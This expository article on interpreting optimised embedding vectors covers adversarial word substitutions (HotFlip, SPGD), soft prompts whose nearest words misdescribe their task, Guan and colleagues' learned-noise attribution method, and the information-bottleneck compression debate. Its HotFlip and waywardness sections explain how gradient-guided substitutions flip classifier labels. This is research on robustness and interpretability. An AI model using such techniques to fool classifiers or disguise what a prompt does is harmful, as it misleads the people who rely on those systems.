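2. Put the named word into the text and run the model again, without any perturbation.
3. Count how often the predicted effect occurs over all the texts, including those where it does not.
4. Repeat the count with a random word from the same list of neighbours.

It matters whether the words are changed one at a time or all together, because SPGD's 59 changes may jointly flip a label even if none of them would do so alone. Reading each change separately would then be misleading. If the label changes, someone also has to check whether the original label is still correct for the new text.

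Sato and colleagues carried out the second step for the examples they printed but gave no count. Barham and Feizi printed the substituted reviews and judged them more grammatical than those from the other methods, with few clear reversals of the true label. They did not report running the classifier on the substituted text.

### Searching over real words

Another way to close the gap is never to leave the vocabulary. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose among actual substitutions. They treated the input as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the current token and 0 everywhere else, so that a substitution moves the 1. In terms of embeddings, the estimated change in the loss from replacing word a with word b is

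g·(w_b − w_a)

SPGD and iAdvT-Text divide this quantity by the distance between the two words, which can change which word ranks higher. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 2 towards a word at a distance of 5, and with a slope of 1 towards a word at a distance of 14. SPGD and iAdvT-Text rank the nearer word higher because its slope is steeper. HotFlip estimates rises of 10 and 14, so it ranks the farther word higher, although a straight-line estimate is less reliable over a longer distance. To make several changes, HotFlip runs a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions and recomputes the gradient after each substitution.

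Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for classifiers that read text character by character. On news articles, it fooled such a classifier more than 90% of the time, even counting only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence. People still understood the altered articles, and the median accuracy of human labellers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Changing words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier by substituting words in reviews. To try to preserve meaning, they required each new word to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the old one and to be the same part of speech. They also did not replace stop words such as "this" or swap one form of a word for another. With one or two substitutions, they found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, a negative review says that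 "enigma" is a good name for a film so obtuse, and changing "good" to "terrific" flips the label. The stronger praise seems to have changed the classifier's output even though it was sarcastic.

Although 41 is a small count, every example in it is a real sentence that the classifier misclassified. At least one example from Sato and colleagues would not have counted, because changing "this" to "that" breaks the rule on stop words. Readable substitutions that preserve the meaning and flip the answer may be rare in word-level classifiers. The count is also low partly because the rules are strict, so it doesn't measure how often a gradient-based reading is correct.

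HotFlip's results also suggest that training on perturbed embeddings is a poor substitute for training on real text changes, at least at the character level. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of texts against the ordinary character-level classifier. Training with AdvT-Text perturbations, adapted to characters, lowered this to 87.43%, and training with actual character flips lowered it to 69.32%.

Restricting a search to real tokens removes the need to translate vectors into words, but it does not make the result readable. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) examines token sequences optimised to affect a model's output in the same way as a natural prompt, using 17 open models and a small model trained on children's stories. Nouns made up the largest share of the optimised tokens, but in models without chat training the most influential token was usually punctuation. A reader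 can identify such a token but still has to work out why it has so much influence.

### When the nearest words describe something else

The strongest evidence against reading vectors by their nearest words comes from continuous prompts, also called soft prompts. These are a few vectors that researchers place before a model's input and train for a task while keeping the model's weights frozen. Continuous prompts add new vectors instead of shifting the embeddings of an existing text, as perturbations do, but translating the vectors into words poses the same problem in both cases.

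Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether a continuous prompt could do one task while its nearest words described another. They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, to minimise

ℓ(p) + γ‖p − e(t)‖₂²/L

Here ℓ(p) is the task loss with prompt p, e(t) holds the embeddings of a chosen text t, L is the number of tokens in t, and γ sets how strongly the optimiser pulls the prompt towards the text. They started each prompt at e(t) and afterwards translated every vector into the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it.

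The experiment used 62 irrelevant texts, either instructions for other tasks or random sentences, on five classification tasks. On four of the tasks, the translated prompts matched the chosen text with an average word overlap of at least 94%, and accuracy fell by at most 2% relative to unrestricted prompts of the same length. On the fifth, which sorts questions by the type of answer, the overlap was 86% and the loss of accuracy was 2.3%. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although it translated exactly into an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts constrained to match a correct description of the task lost about 1.6% of their accuracy on average, and those constrained to match irrelevant texts lost 1.4%, so prompts did not perform better when their translations described the task.

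Khashabi and colleagues explain this by how vectors are translated into tokens. Every vector in the region of embedding space around a token translates into that token, but the model's later layers can process two vectors from the same region very differently. A deeper network has more capacity to do so. Consistent with this, the loss of accuracy on film reviews shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

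The researchers trained these prompts to be misleading, so the experiment proves that such vectors exist, not that most optimised vectors are like this. Very short prompts were harder to make misleading, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%. A perturbation of a single word may still have enough room to mislead, because it only has to change the answer for one text, while a continuous prompt has to work for a whole dataset. An SPGD perturbation is already misleading in the same way if it flips a label while every vector stays nearest to its original word, since the lookup returns the original review.

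### Reading optimised vectors in larger models

Later studies confirm that nearest words are unreliable but differ on how unreliable. Patel and colleagues state that the nearest tokens of a soft prompt are gibberish and that replacing the prompt with them loses the entire performance gain. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. On yes/no questions, the small model T5-small scored 62% with a soft prompt and 38% without one. These figures add up to 100, so the prompt may have only switched the model's constant answer from "no" to "yes".

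*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. The researchers trained one to three vectors for object detection, starting from the embedding of a space. The paper reports that replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch keeps most of the improvement. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the nearest text tokens stay close to the initial space, which the researchers chose because it leaves a prompt's meaning unchanged. The image patches may be more informative than the text tokens, since the nearest patches showed the object when the researchers withheld its name.

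Researchers can ask the model what a vector means instead of looking up its neighbours. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained the embedding of one invented word in Gemma-3-4B-IT until requests using the word produced a particular kind of answer, such as a short or flattering one. They then asked the model for synonyms, put each synonym in place of the invented word and measured the effect. The work on perturbations lacks a substitution test like this "plug-in evaluation".

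Across seven behaviours, the invented words closed 92% of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples. The first synonym closed 25% and the best one 39%. Some effective synonyms make little sense to people, so a rule that synonyms must look sensible would exclude them. In an informal trial, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

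Many of the synonyms seem to reflect the word the optimiser started from. Hewitt and colleagues initialised the word for short answers at "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. They initialised the word for answers full of "like" at "single", and the synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which closed between 1% and 5% of the gap. For short answers, "exact" closed 36% of the gap, but the starting word "accurate" closed 27%, so training isn't needed to explain most of that effect. A perturbation has the same weakness, because it starts at a real word and usually stays near it.

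Longer descriptions worked better, closing 83% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues produced them by asking the model a dozen questions about the invented word and having a stronger model summarise the answers. However, the answers often showed the behaviour, so the summariser could describe it without using the model's account of the vector. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

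Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate soft prompts into task descriptions. They used the descriptions as prompts and scored the output by its overlap with the correct answers. The translations scored 0.22, about 32% of the soft prompts' 0.7, while an earlier method that needs no trained translator reached 13% of the soft prompts' score. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. The comparison with soft prompts understates how well the translator works, because even the original task descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. However, the translator's score is somewhat inflated because they sampled ten translations per task and kept the one that did best on training data.

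A trained translator can also produce a fluent description that is wrong. It described a soft prompt for rating films on a five-point scale as an instruction to sort sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. A reader couldn't detect the mistake from the wording alone and would have to run the description as a prompt to find it.

The vision-language study ran the comparison that best isolates what the trained vectors contribute. It had the model describe the objects in the training images, once with the soft prompt active and once without it, and condensed each set of descriptions into a written prompt. On a detection score from 0 to 100, the prompt written from descriptions made with the soft prompt reached 12.5, the one made without it reached 12.2, and the soft prompts reached 14.7. Using the soft prompt to produce the descriptions therefore added only 0.3 points,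 raising the score on ten datasets and lowering it on the other ten.

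## Learning a noise distribution for each word

Translating an optimised vector into words is unreliable. *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this step by computing a single number per word. The method adds random noise to every embedding and measures how much noise can be added to each word before a chosen hidden state changes noticeably. If the embedding of "the" can move a long way with little effect, the hidden state depends little on "the". In the paper's example sentence, "It is very funny!", the noise is wide for "It" and narrow for "funny".

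### The loss and its two terms

Let x_i be the embedding of the i-th word, K the number of entries in it, Φ the part of the model up to the chosen layer, and s = Φ(x) the hidden state. The noisy embedding is

x̃_i = x_i + ε_i, with ε_i drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_i² in every entry

Each word has its own standard deviation σ_i, which all K of its entries share. The model's weights stay frozen, and the optimiser looks for the values of σ that minimise

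L(σ) = E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² − λ Σ H(X̃_i|s)

E is the average over the noise, and λ is a positive weight. The first term penalises noise that moves the hidden state, and the second rewards wide noise. The entropy of a Gaussian has a simple formula:

H(X̃_i|s) = K log σ_i + (K/2) log(2πe)

Guan and colleagues use this as their estimate of H(X_i|s), the information about word i that the hidden state discards. Doubling σ_i adds K bits to it. They also divide the squared distance by the variance of s over many sentences, which gives the loss they minimise in practice:

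L(σ) = −Σ log σ_i + E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / (Kλ var(s))

Each optimisation step draws noise, runs the model up to the chosen layer and adjusts each σ_i using its gradient. The tutorial *merge two notebooks* (Frozenmad, 2019) repeats this step 5,000 times. For a 14-token sentence at BERT's third layer, the run took just under two minutes.

Guan and colleagues describe the first term as maximum likelihood and the second as maximum entropy. The likelihood argument rests on the assumption that the closer an input's hidden state is to s, the more likely that input is to have produced s, with the log-probability falling in proportion to the squared distance. The maximum-entropy principle is to choose the widest distribution that fits the evidence. The original input reproduces s exactly, so the first term alone would shrink all the noise to zero. The second term alone would widen the noise without limit.

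The balance between them has a more exact interpretation. Up to a constant factor and an added constant, the loss is the KL divergence between the noise distribution and

p(x̃) ∝ exp(−‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / (λ var(s)))

This is the distribution of inputs that an observer would infer from seeing s blurred by Gaussian noise of variance λ var(s)/2, if the observer considered every point in embedding space equally plausible beforehand. Any such measurement needs a tolerance for small differences, and here λ sets it. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020), which applies the method to images, makes the tolerance explicit by maximising the entropy of the input while keeping the squared change in the hidden state below a small constant τ. In both versions, the amount of "discarded" information depends on the tolerance the researcher chooses.

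### Two words and one hidden number

The calculation is short enough to do by hand when each embedding is a single number. Let s = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ and λ var(s) = 0.08. The noise changes s by 2ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, and since the two noises are independent, the expected squared change is 4σ₁² + 0.25σ₂². The loss is

L = −log σ₁ − log σ₂ + (4σ₁² + 0.25σ₂²)/0.08

Setting the derivative with respect to σ₁ to zero gives 1/σ₁ = 100σ₁, so σ₁ = 0.1. For the second word, 1/σ₂ = 6.25σ₂, so σ₂ = 0.4. Since σ₂ is four times σ₁ and log₂ 4 = 2, the hidden state by this measure discards two more bits about the second word than about the first.

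The entropies themselves are −1.27 and 0.73 bits. These values aren't literal amounts of discarded information, which can't be negative. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units, so measuring the embeddings in units a tenth as large would raise both values by 3.3 bits but leave their difference at two bits.

### The link to gradients

The same derivation works for any model when the noise is small. Let J_i be the derivative of s with respect to word i, a matrix with one column for each entry of the embedding, and let ‖J_i‖² be the sum of its squared entries. The expected squared change in the hidden state is then about Σ σ_i²‖J_i‖², and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

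σ_i² = Kλ var(s) / (2‖J_i‖²)

The entropy of word i is therefore

H(X̃_i|s) = −K log(‖J_i‖/√var(s)) + (K/2) log λ + a constant that depends only on K

Only ‖J_i‖ differs between words here. For small noise, the method therefore amounts to a gradient norm divided by the spread of the hidden state, on a logarithmic scale, and it ranks words exactly as the gradient norm does. λ adds the same amount to every word's entropy, so it doesn't change the differences between words. Quadrupling it, for example, doubles every σ and adds K bits to every entropy. The differences are more meaningful than the absolute values, which partly reflect the researcher's choice of λ.

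Frozenmad's tutorial provides a check on the formula, which predicts that σ is inversely proportional to the size of a word's weight. The tutorial defines a hidden state as a weighted sum of five "words", each made of 256 random numbers, with weights of 10, 20, 5, −20 and −10. The optimiser found σ values of 0.0032, 0.0016, 0.0063, 0.0016 and 0.0031, which match the prediction to within about 1%. Other runs matched less closely. In the one printed in the code's documentation, nlp-recipes' *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (2019), σ for the second word is about 15% too large relative to the first.

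The entropy measures how precisely the hidden state fixes a position in embedding space. Almost none of those positions belong to a word, so the entropy has little to do with how many bits it takes to identify a word. The third word's σ is four times the second's, which adds two bits of entropy for each of the 256 entries, or 512 bits in total. Picking one word from Barham and Feizi's vocabulary takes only 16.4 bits.

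When the noise is larger, the hidden state no longer changes in proportion to it, so λ can affect the ranking. Suppose the second word in the earlier example changes s by 0.5ε₂ + ε₂² instead of 0.5ε₂. With λ var(s) = 0.08, the optimum is σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₂ = 0.25, so the hidden state still discards more about the second word. With λ var(s) = 8, the optimum is σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.89, which reverses the order. Both orders are valid because they describe changes of different sizes. For larger changes, learned noise can add information to a gradient, which describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. But a researcher who reports a ranking should show that it holds for several values of λ. Guan and colleagues give no value for λ and do not report such a check.

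### What the assumptions leave out

Guan and colleagues start from the mutual information between sentences and hidden states. They treat the entropy of the sentences as constant for a given dataset, write the conditional entropy as an average over sentences, and split each sentence's term into a sum over its words. The last step requires the words to be independent given the hidden state, which is rarely true even in simple models.

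In the two-word example, raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 4 leaves s unchanged. The inputs that produce s form a long diagonal line, but independent noise can't follow a diagonal, so the optimiser finds only a small region around the original point. Suppose both numbers vary independently across sentences with a standard deviation of 1, and an observer sees s with the blur that λ implies, a standard deviation of 0.2. The observer's remaining uncertainty is 0.26 about x₁ and 0.97 about x₂, while the learned values are much smaller, at 0.1 and 0.4. The learned σ₂ therefore makes the hidden state look informative about x₂, when it reveals almost nothing. In this linear case, σ_i is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer already knew every other word.

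In *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, which presents a companion method for images, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguished how much of the input a network uses to compute a hidden state from how much can be recovered from that state. For example, if a network computes only the sum of all the pixels, every pixel affects the result, but no single pixel can be recovered from it. They used the learned-noise measure, which they call "strict information discarding", for the first quantity. For the second, they trained a decoder to rebuild the input from the hidden state and measured how much the decoder's output varied under the noise.

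The two measures can also differ in the other direction. In "the United States of America", a hidden state could ignore the last word, and a reader of that hidden state could still guess it from the rest. Learned noise would be wide on "America", which correctly shows that the hidden state does not use the word's embedding, but does not show that the information is gone. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later extended the approach to relationships between words.

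A second assumption is that the noise is equally wide in every direction of a word's embedding. In an example with two-number embeddings, the hidden state depends on the first number of word A with a slope of 2 and doesn't depend on the second. It depends on both numbers of word B, each through a separate hidden entry with a slope of √2. Both words have ‖J_i‖² = 4 and get the same σ, although the hidden state has lost one of word A's two numbers. σ therefore doesn't show which of a word's properties survive, such as whether a layer has kept grammatical number and dropped everything else. Ma and colleagues learned a separate σ for every pixel. One could do the same for every entry of an embedding, but would then have many more values to interpret.

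The Gaussian form has a related weakness. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in each of K entries has a typical length of σ√K, but it moves the embedding by only about σ along any particular direction. In the baseline classifier described earlier, "good" and "bad" are about 14 apart in 256 dimensions. Noise with a σ of 0.9 has about that length, but it moves "good" only about 0.9 towards or away from "bad". Wide noise on "good" is therefore no evidence that the hidden state would stay the same if "bad" replaced it. Substituting the word would test this directly. Researchers have kept the Gaussian form because it is convenient. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) again uses independent Gaussian noise to split the entropy of an image into a sum over its pixels.

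The entries of a hidden state can have very different spreads. In Frozenmad's tutorial, nearly all the spreads printed for BERT lie between 0.3 and 1, but two are 2.5 and 4.1. The published formula uses a single variance for the whole hidden state, so those two entries could dominate the squared distance. The tutorial reduces this problem by supplying a separate spread for each entry. Even then, an entry that no later layer uses counts as much as one that decides the answer. A small σ therefore shows that a word affects the hidden state, but the effect may never reach the output. Guan and colleagues make a similar distinction between the information a hidden state uses and a word's contribution to the prediction.

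### Scores for a word's attributes

Guan and colleagues also wanted to know what kind of information about a word remains. For "tragic", a hidden state might encode the exact word or only that it is an emotional adjective. They represent such a concept c by a set of words, such as "happy", "sorrowful" and "sad", which they take from knowledge bases. Writing p(x′|s) for the probability that s came from a sentence with x′ in the i-th position, they define

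A_i = log p(x_i|s) − the average of log p(x′|s) over random words

A_c = the average of log p(x′|s) over the words in c − the average of log p(x′|s) over random words

r_(i,c) = A_i − A_c

A_i measures how strongly the hidden state favours the actual word over random words, and A_c does the same for the concept's words. Subtracting A_c from A_i removes what the word shares with the concept and leaves r_(i,c). If r_(i,c) is small for "tragic", the hidden state hardly distinguishes it from other emotional adjectives.

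The probabilities come from the learned noise, and this limits the scores severely. For a Gaussian centred on x_i, log p(x′|s) is a constant minus ‖x′ − x_i‖²/(2σ_i²). The random words cancel out of r, which leaves

r_(i,c) = D_c/(2σ_i²)

where D_c is the mean squared distance from x_i to the words in c. Suppose D is 400 for random words, 200 for emotional adjectives and 150 for negative adjectives. At a layer where σ_i² = 25, A_i is 8, and r is 4 for emotional adjectives and 3 for negative ones. At a deeper layer where σ_i² = 50, A_i is 4, and the two values of r are 2 and 1.5.

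The ratio between the concepts is the same at both layers because it depends only on distances between embeddings, which the layers do not affect. The choice of layer affects r only through σ_i. A fall in r from one layer to the next therefore reflects only the rise in σ_i and is not separate evidence that deeper layers rely more on shared attributes. Testing whether a layer keeps "emotional" but drops the difference between "tragic" and "sad" would require noise that is wider in some directions than in others.

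### A test on reversed sequences

Guan and colleagues tested the method on a task where they could predict which words should matter. They generated random sequences of the symbols a, b, c and d and trained a two-layer LSTM to output each sequence in reverse. Its encoder processes the input, and its decoder produces the output one symbol at a time, using its own earlier symbols and attention to the encoder. Test accuracy was 81.21%. They then learned the noise for the last hidden layer at each time step and mapped the values of σ, with a row for each step and a column for each symbol.

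Guan and colleagues describe one step in detail, in which the decoder has received "c" and "b" and should output "a" next. The hidden state at that step mainly encodes the decoder's "c" and "b" and the encoder's "a", "b" and "c". They suggest that the model uses the decoder's recent symbols to find the matching place in the input, and gets the next symbol by comparing the two. Over the whole map, the low-noise encoder positions move backwards as the output grows, as they should in a model that reverses its input.

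They drew the same map with three older methods. The gradient method averages the absolute derivatives over the entries of each embedding. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a hidden unit's value back through the network and divides it among the inputs at every layer. The perturbation method, which Fong and Vedaldi developed for images, removes as much of the input as it can while keeping the result unchanged. The gradient and perturbation methods also showed the reversal, though less clearly. So did integrated gradients, a refinement of the gradient method tested in the supplement. Relevance propagation showed no clear pattern.

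The test shows that learned noise can recover a sensible pattern, but it is weak evidence that the method is better than gradients. Guan and colleagues compared the maps by eye and gave no score, such as how often the smallest σ falls on the expected symbol. They also didn't show a map for an untrained LSTM, which would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture. Because the trained model makes a fair number of mistakes, the map that shows reversal most clearly may not be the one that most accurately shows what the model does.

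For small noise, σ ranks the symbols in each row exactly as the gradient norm does. The clearer map could be due to larger noise, the shading, or the baseline's use of average absolute derivatives without normalisation. A map of ‖J_i‖/√var(s) on the same scale would have helped to separate these explanations.

### The claim of coherency

The main advantage Guan and colleagues claim over other methods is "coherency", meaning that results are comparable across time steps, layers and models. They show a gradient map in which the third layer stands out only because its weights are large. They argue that mutual information should avoid this bias because it measures how strongly two quantities are related, whatever form the relationship takes.

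The small-noise formula shows that the method corrects for the overall scale of a hidden state. Multiplying s by 4 multiplies ‖J_i‖ by 4 and var(s) by 16, and the two effects cancel. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this on an image classifier trained to recognise birds. They divided the weights and biases of one layer by 4 and multiplied the next layer's weights by 4, which leaves the network's output unchanged. This changed the size of the gradient-based results, but their own measure stayed consistent. However, their measure also divides by the hidden state's typical variation, so it would pass this test by design. A gradient norm divided by the standard deviation of s would pass too.

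A reversible change to the hidden state can alter the learned noise, even though it leaves mutual information unchanged. If a hidden state holds x₁ and x₂ separately, each with a standard deviation of 1, the method gives the two words the same σ. If the layer instead outputs x₁ and x₁ + 0.1x₂, the next layer can still recover both numbers exactly by subtraction, so no information is lost. But ‖J₁‖² is now 2 and ‖J₂‖² is 0.01, so σ₂ is 14 times σ₁, and the method's estimate of the information discarded is 3.8 bits higher for the second word than for the first.

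The scale and dimension of the input embeddings also affect comparisons between models. If a model's embeddings were twice as long and its first layer's weights half as large, it would compute the same function, but every σ would double and every word's entropy would rise by K bits. Normalising by var(s) doesn't correct for this. Models with embeddings of different dimensions also have different values of K, which multiplies the whole entropy. Dividing σ by the spread of the embeddings and reporting bits per entry would remove both effects. Neither affects comparisons between layers of one model, because the embeddings are the same.

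Even comparisons between layers depend on how the researcher normalises the distance. Guan and colleagues divide by the variance of s across sentences, so a word's entropy rises when a layer becomes less sensitive to it relative to that variance. Ma and colleagues divide by the average squared change that a small fixed amount of input noise causes at the layer. They then adjust λ for each layer until the learned noise causes 1.5 times that change. If the noise is small, any layer that is equally sensitive to all pixels gets the same σ for every pixel, however weak its sensitivity. Their measure then rises only when a layer's sensitivity is spread less evenly over the pixels, so the two papers can rank the same layers differently.

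## What each layer discards, and how this changes in training

Guan and colleagues applied learned noise to four trained models: BERT, a small Transformer without pretraining, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of consecutive words. They trained each on three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, CoLA contains sentences labelled grammatically acceptable or unacceptable, and QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. The CoLA score is the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

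| Model | SST-2 (accuracy) | CoLA (correlation) | QQP (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.23% | 0.611 | 91.29% |
| Transformer | 82.45% | 0.156 | 76.37% |
| LSTM | 84.86% | 0.130 | 86.58% |
| CNN | 82.00% | 0.099 | 80.99% |

The three models without pretraining do little better than guessing on CoLA, so a map of the words they use there describes models that have hardly learned the task.

### Words that reach the output

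Guan and colleagues first learned the noise for the hidden state that feeds the output layer. They sampled 100 sentences from each dataset and counted which words each model used most often. They print the counts for SST-2, where BERT's list included "film", "little" and "comedy", while the other models' lists were mostly stop words such as "and", "the" and "a".

This is the paper's best-supported finding about words, but the counts are biased towards common words. A model that used every word equally would also have "the" near the top of its list. Dividing each count by the number of times the word occurs in the 100 sentences would correct for this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so. BERT's list is still informative because it leaves out the most common words, but the other three may show little more than word frequency.

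In the example sentences, the LSTM and the CNN used runs of consecutive words, while BERT and the Transformer used separate words and phrases. On CoLA, the LSTM used almost the whole sentence. Guan and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's recurrent structure makes single words hard to filter out. This is plausible, but they did not test an untrained LSTM, which might show the same pattern.

### One sentence through the layers

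Guan and colleagues followed words through a model by joining the hidden states of all positions in a layer into one long vector and learning the noise for that vector. They compared the four models on a single SST-2 sentence, which praises a "rare bird" of a film for its charm. In BERT, the noise widened first on "to" and "it", and in the last layers on "enough". It stayed narrow on "charm" and "memorable". The Transformer retained "memorable" but did not separate "to" from "bird". The LSTM increasingly retained more of the first half of the sentence than the second, and lost "memorable", which is in the second half. The CNN's layers have no comparable order, because four of them work in parallel on windows of different widths.

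In every model except the CNN, the measured information fell from layer to layer. This is expected because each layer computes its output from the layer below and can't contain information about the input that the layer below has lost. Measurements made with learned noise don't have to fall in this way, since they also depend on how the researcher normalises the distance. The steady fall is therefore a mild check on the measure and adds little to what we know about the models.

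The results on word attributes come from a single word, "unhappiness", in the phrase "domestic tension and unhappiness". The score r, defined in the previous section, is small when a hidden state hardly distinguishes a word from others that share a concept with it. This score fell with depth in all four models. Every model except the Transformer relied most on the concept "negative emotion" and less on "noun" and the set of all words. Guan and colleagues conclude that deeper layers rely more on shared attributes and that BERT distinguishes attributes best.

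However, the ratios between the concepts' scores again depend only on distances in the embedding table. "Negative emotion" comes first because words for negative emotions lie closer to "unhappiness" than most nouns do. Guan and colleagues defend the LSTM and the CNN by noting that their largest r is more than 1.2 times their smallest, but this too is a ratio of squared distances between embeddings. The Transformer's poor result may also come from its embeddings, which Guan and colleagues initialized randomly in another experiment. If they did the same here, and training on SST-2 hardly moved the embedding of a rare word like "unhappiness", all the concepts would be about equally far from it.

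Guan and colleagues also show only one sentence for their regularisation experiment. They trained three-layer Transformers on SST-2 with different strengths of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With the strongest penalty, 0.0001, the last hidden layer encoded only the word "rare". With half that penalty it also encoded "charm", but not other important words such as "memorable". These models were also less accurate, and Guan and colleagues propose using the measure to choose the penalty. Accuracy on held-out data would lead to the same choice with less computation. The map adds a possible reason for the low accuracy, which is that the last layer loses important words, and a count over many sentences could confirm it.

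### Information over the course of training

Guan and colleagues also plotted how the information in each layer of the LSTM and BERT changed during training. The LSTM's layers first gained information and then lost it. BERT's layers changed less, and mainly the last few changed. Guan and colleagues think the LSTM first passes as much of the input as possible to its last layers and then drops what it doesn't need. They don't say which dataset or how many sentences they used for these plots.

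BERT also started with pretrained weights, while the LSTM had to learn everything from the classification task, so the contrast between them may have little to do with architecture. Checkpoints from pretraining, which other researchers use to see when grammatical structure emerges, would show whether BERT's layers had gone through a similar rise and fall earlier.

The length of the embeddings also affects these curves. If training makes the embeddings longer, σ can grow with them, and the curve falls even though the hidden states distinguish the words as well as before.

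### Two measures for image networks

Ma and colleagues drew similar curves for ResNet-32, an image classifier, and report that the discarding in its high layers agreed with information-bottleneck theory, which the next part explains. They used both strict information discarding and their decoder-based measure, reconstruction uncertainty, which gives pixel i the score

Ĥ_i = ½ log E(x̂_i − μ_i)² + ½ log(2πe)

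Here x̂_i is the rebuilt value of the pixel and μ_i is its mean. The optimiser now finds the noise that maximises this score, under the same limit on how far the hidden state may move.

Ma and colleagues assume that μ_i equals the original pixel, which is false when the decoder is poor. A decoder that returned the same grey image for every input would produce no spread around its own mean, so the uncertainty would look minimal even though the decoder had recovered nothing.

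They tested nine networks: AlexNet, two VGG networks, three ResNets and three auto-encoders, which compress an image and rebuild it. The training images were small photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and photographs of birds, and none of the networks processed text.

Some of the results are sensible. When Ma and colleagues damaged a ResNet by inserting a block without the usual shortcut around it, the network discarded more information, especially at that block. But classifiers and auto-encoders had similar values of strict information discarding. A measure of what the task makes a network keep should have given them different values, because a classifier can drop the background of a photograph while an auto-encoder has to rebuild it. Ma and colleagues also warn that a high value isn't a defect, because a network that discards more may be more robust to noise. Pruning a VGG network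 lowered its strict information discarding, which they take as a sign that it may have become easier to disturb.

### The dispute over compression

According to information-bottleneck theory, a good hidden state T keeps what the input X reveals about the label Y and drops the rest. It minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training achieves this without being told to. They trained small networks, with layers 12 to 2 units wide, to classify 4,096 patterns of twelve binary digits, and repeated the training from 50 random starting points. Each hidden unit applied tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only the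 bin into which each unit's output fell.

The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each training step from a small sample of the data. They believed the compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

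In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared. In larger networks trained on handwritten digits and measured with a different estimator, again only tanh layers compressed.

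They explained the difference with a single unit that computes tanh(wx) for a normally distributed input x. With a weight w of 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the bin reveals about 4.9 bits about x. With a weight of 100, nearly 99% of the outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the bin reveals little more than one bit, the sign of x. Weights tend to grow in training, so the measured information falls. Yet anyone can recover x from the exact output by inverting tanh and dividing by w, so the loss comes from the binning rather than the unit.

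In testing the rest of the theory, Saxe and colleagues also found that training on all the data at every step, which removes the random fluctuations, produced comparable compression. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to generalise. When only some of a network's inputs were relevant to the task, the network did lose information about the irrelevant ones, but it did so while fitting the labels rather than in a later phase.

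*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) states that in any deterministic network with strictly increasing units such as tanh, the mutual information is H(X) for almost any weights if X has finitely many possible values. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, that is 12 bits throughout training. If X is continuous, the mutual information is infinite. The rise and fall in the earlier experiments therefore came from the bins, and with smaller bins the curves flattened out towards 12 bits.

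Mutual information becomes meaningful when noise is part of how the network operates. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both in training and in use. On handwritten digits, the network made 51 errors when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 50 without noise. At a standard deviation of 0.5, it made about 2,200.

Their smallest example has one noisy tanh unit and four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. If the noise is small, the unit's output can at first distinguish all four inputs, which takes 2 bits. As the weight grows, tanh pushes the outputs for the first class together until the noise hides their differences, and the information falls to 0.81 bits, enough to identify only the class. With larger noise, the same training causes no compression, because the three inputs are never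 distinguishable and the information only rises as the classes move apart.

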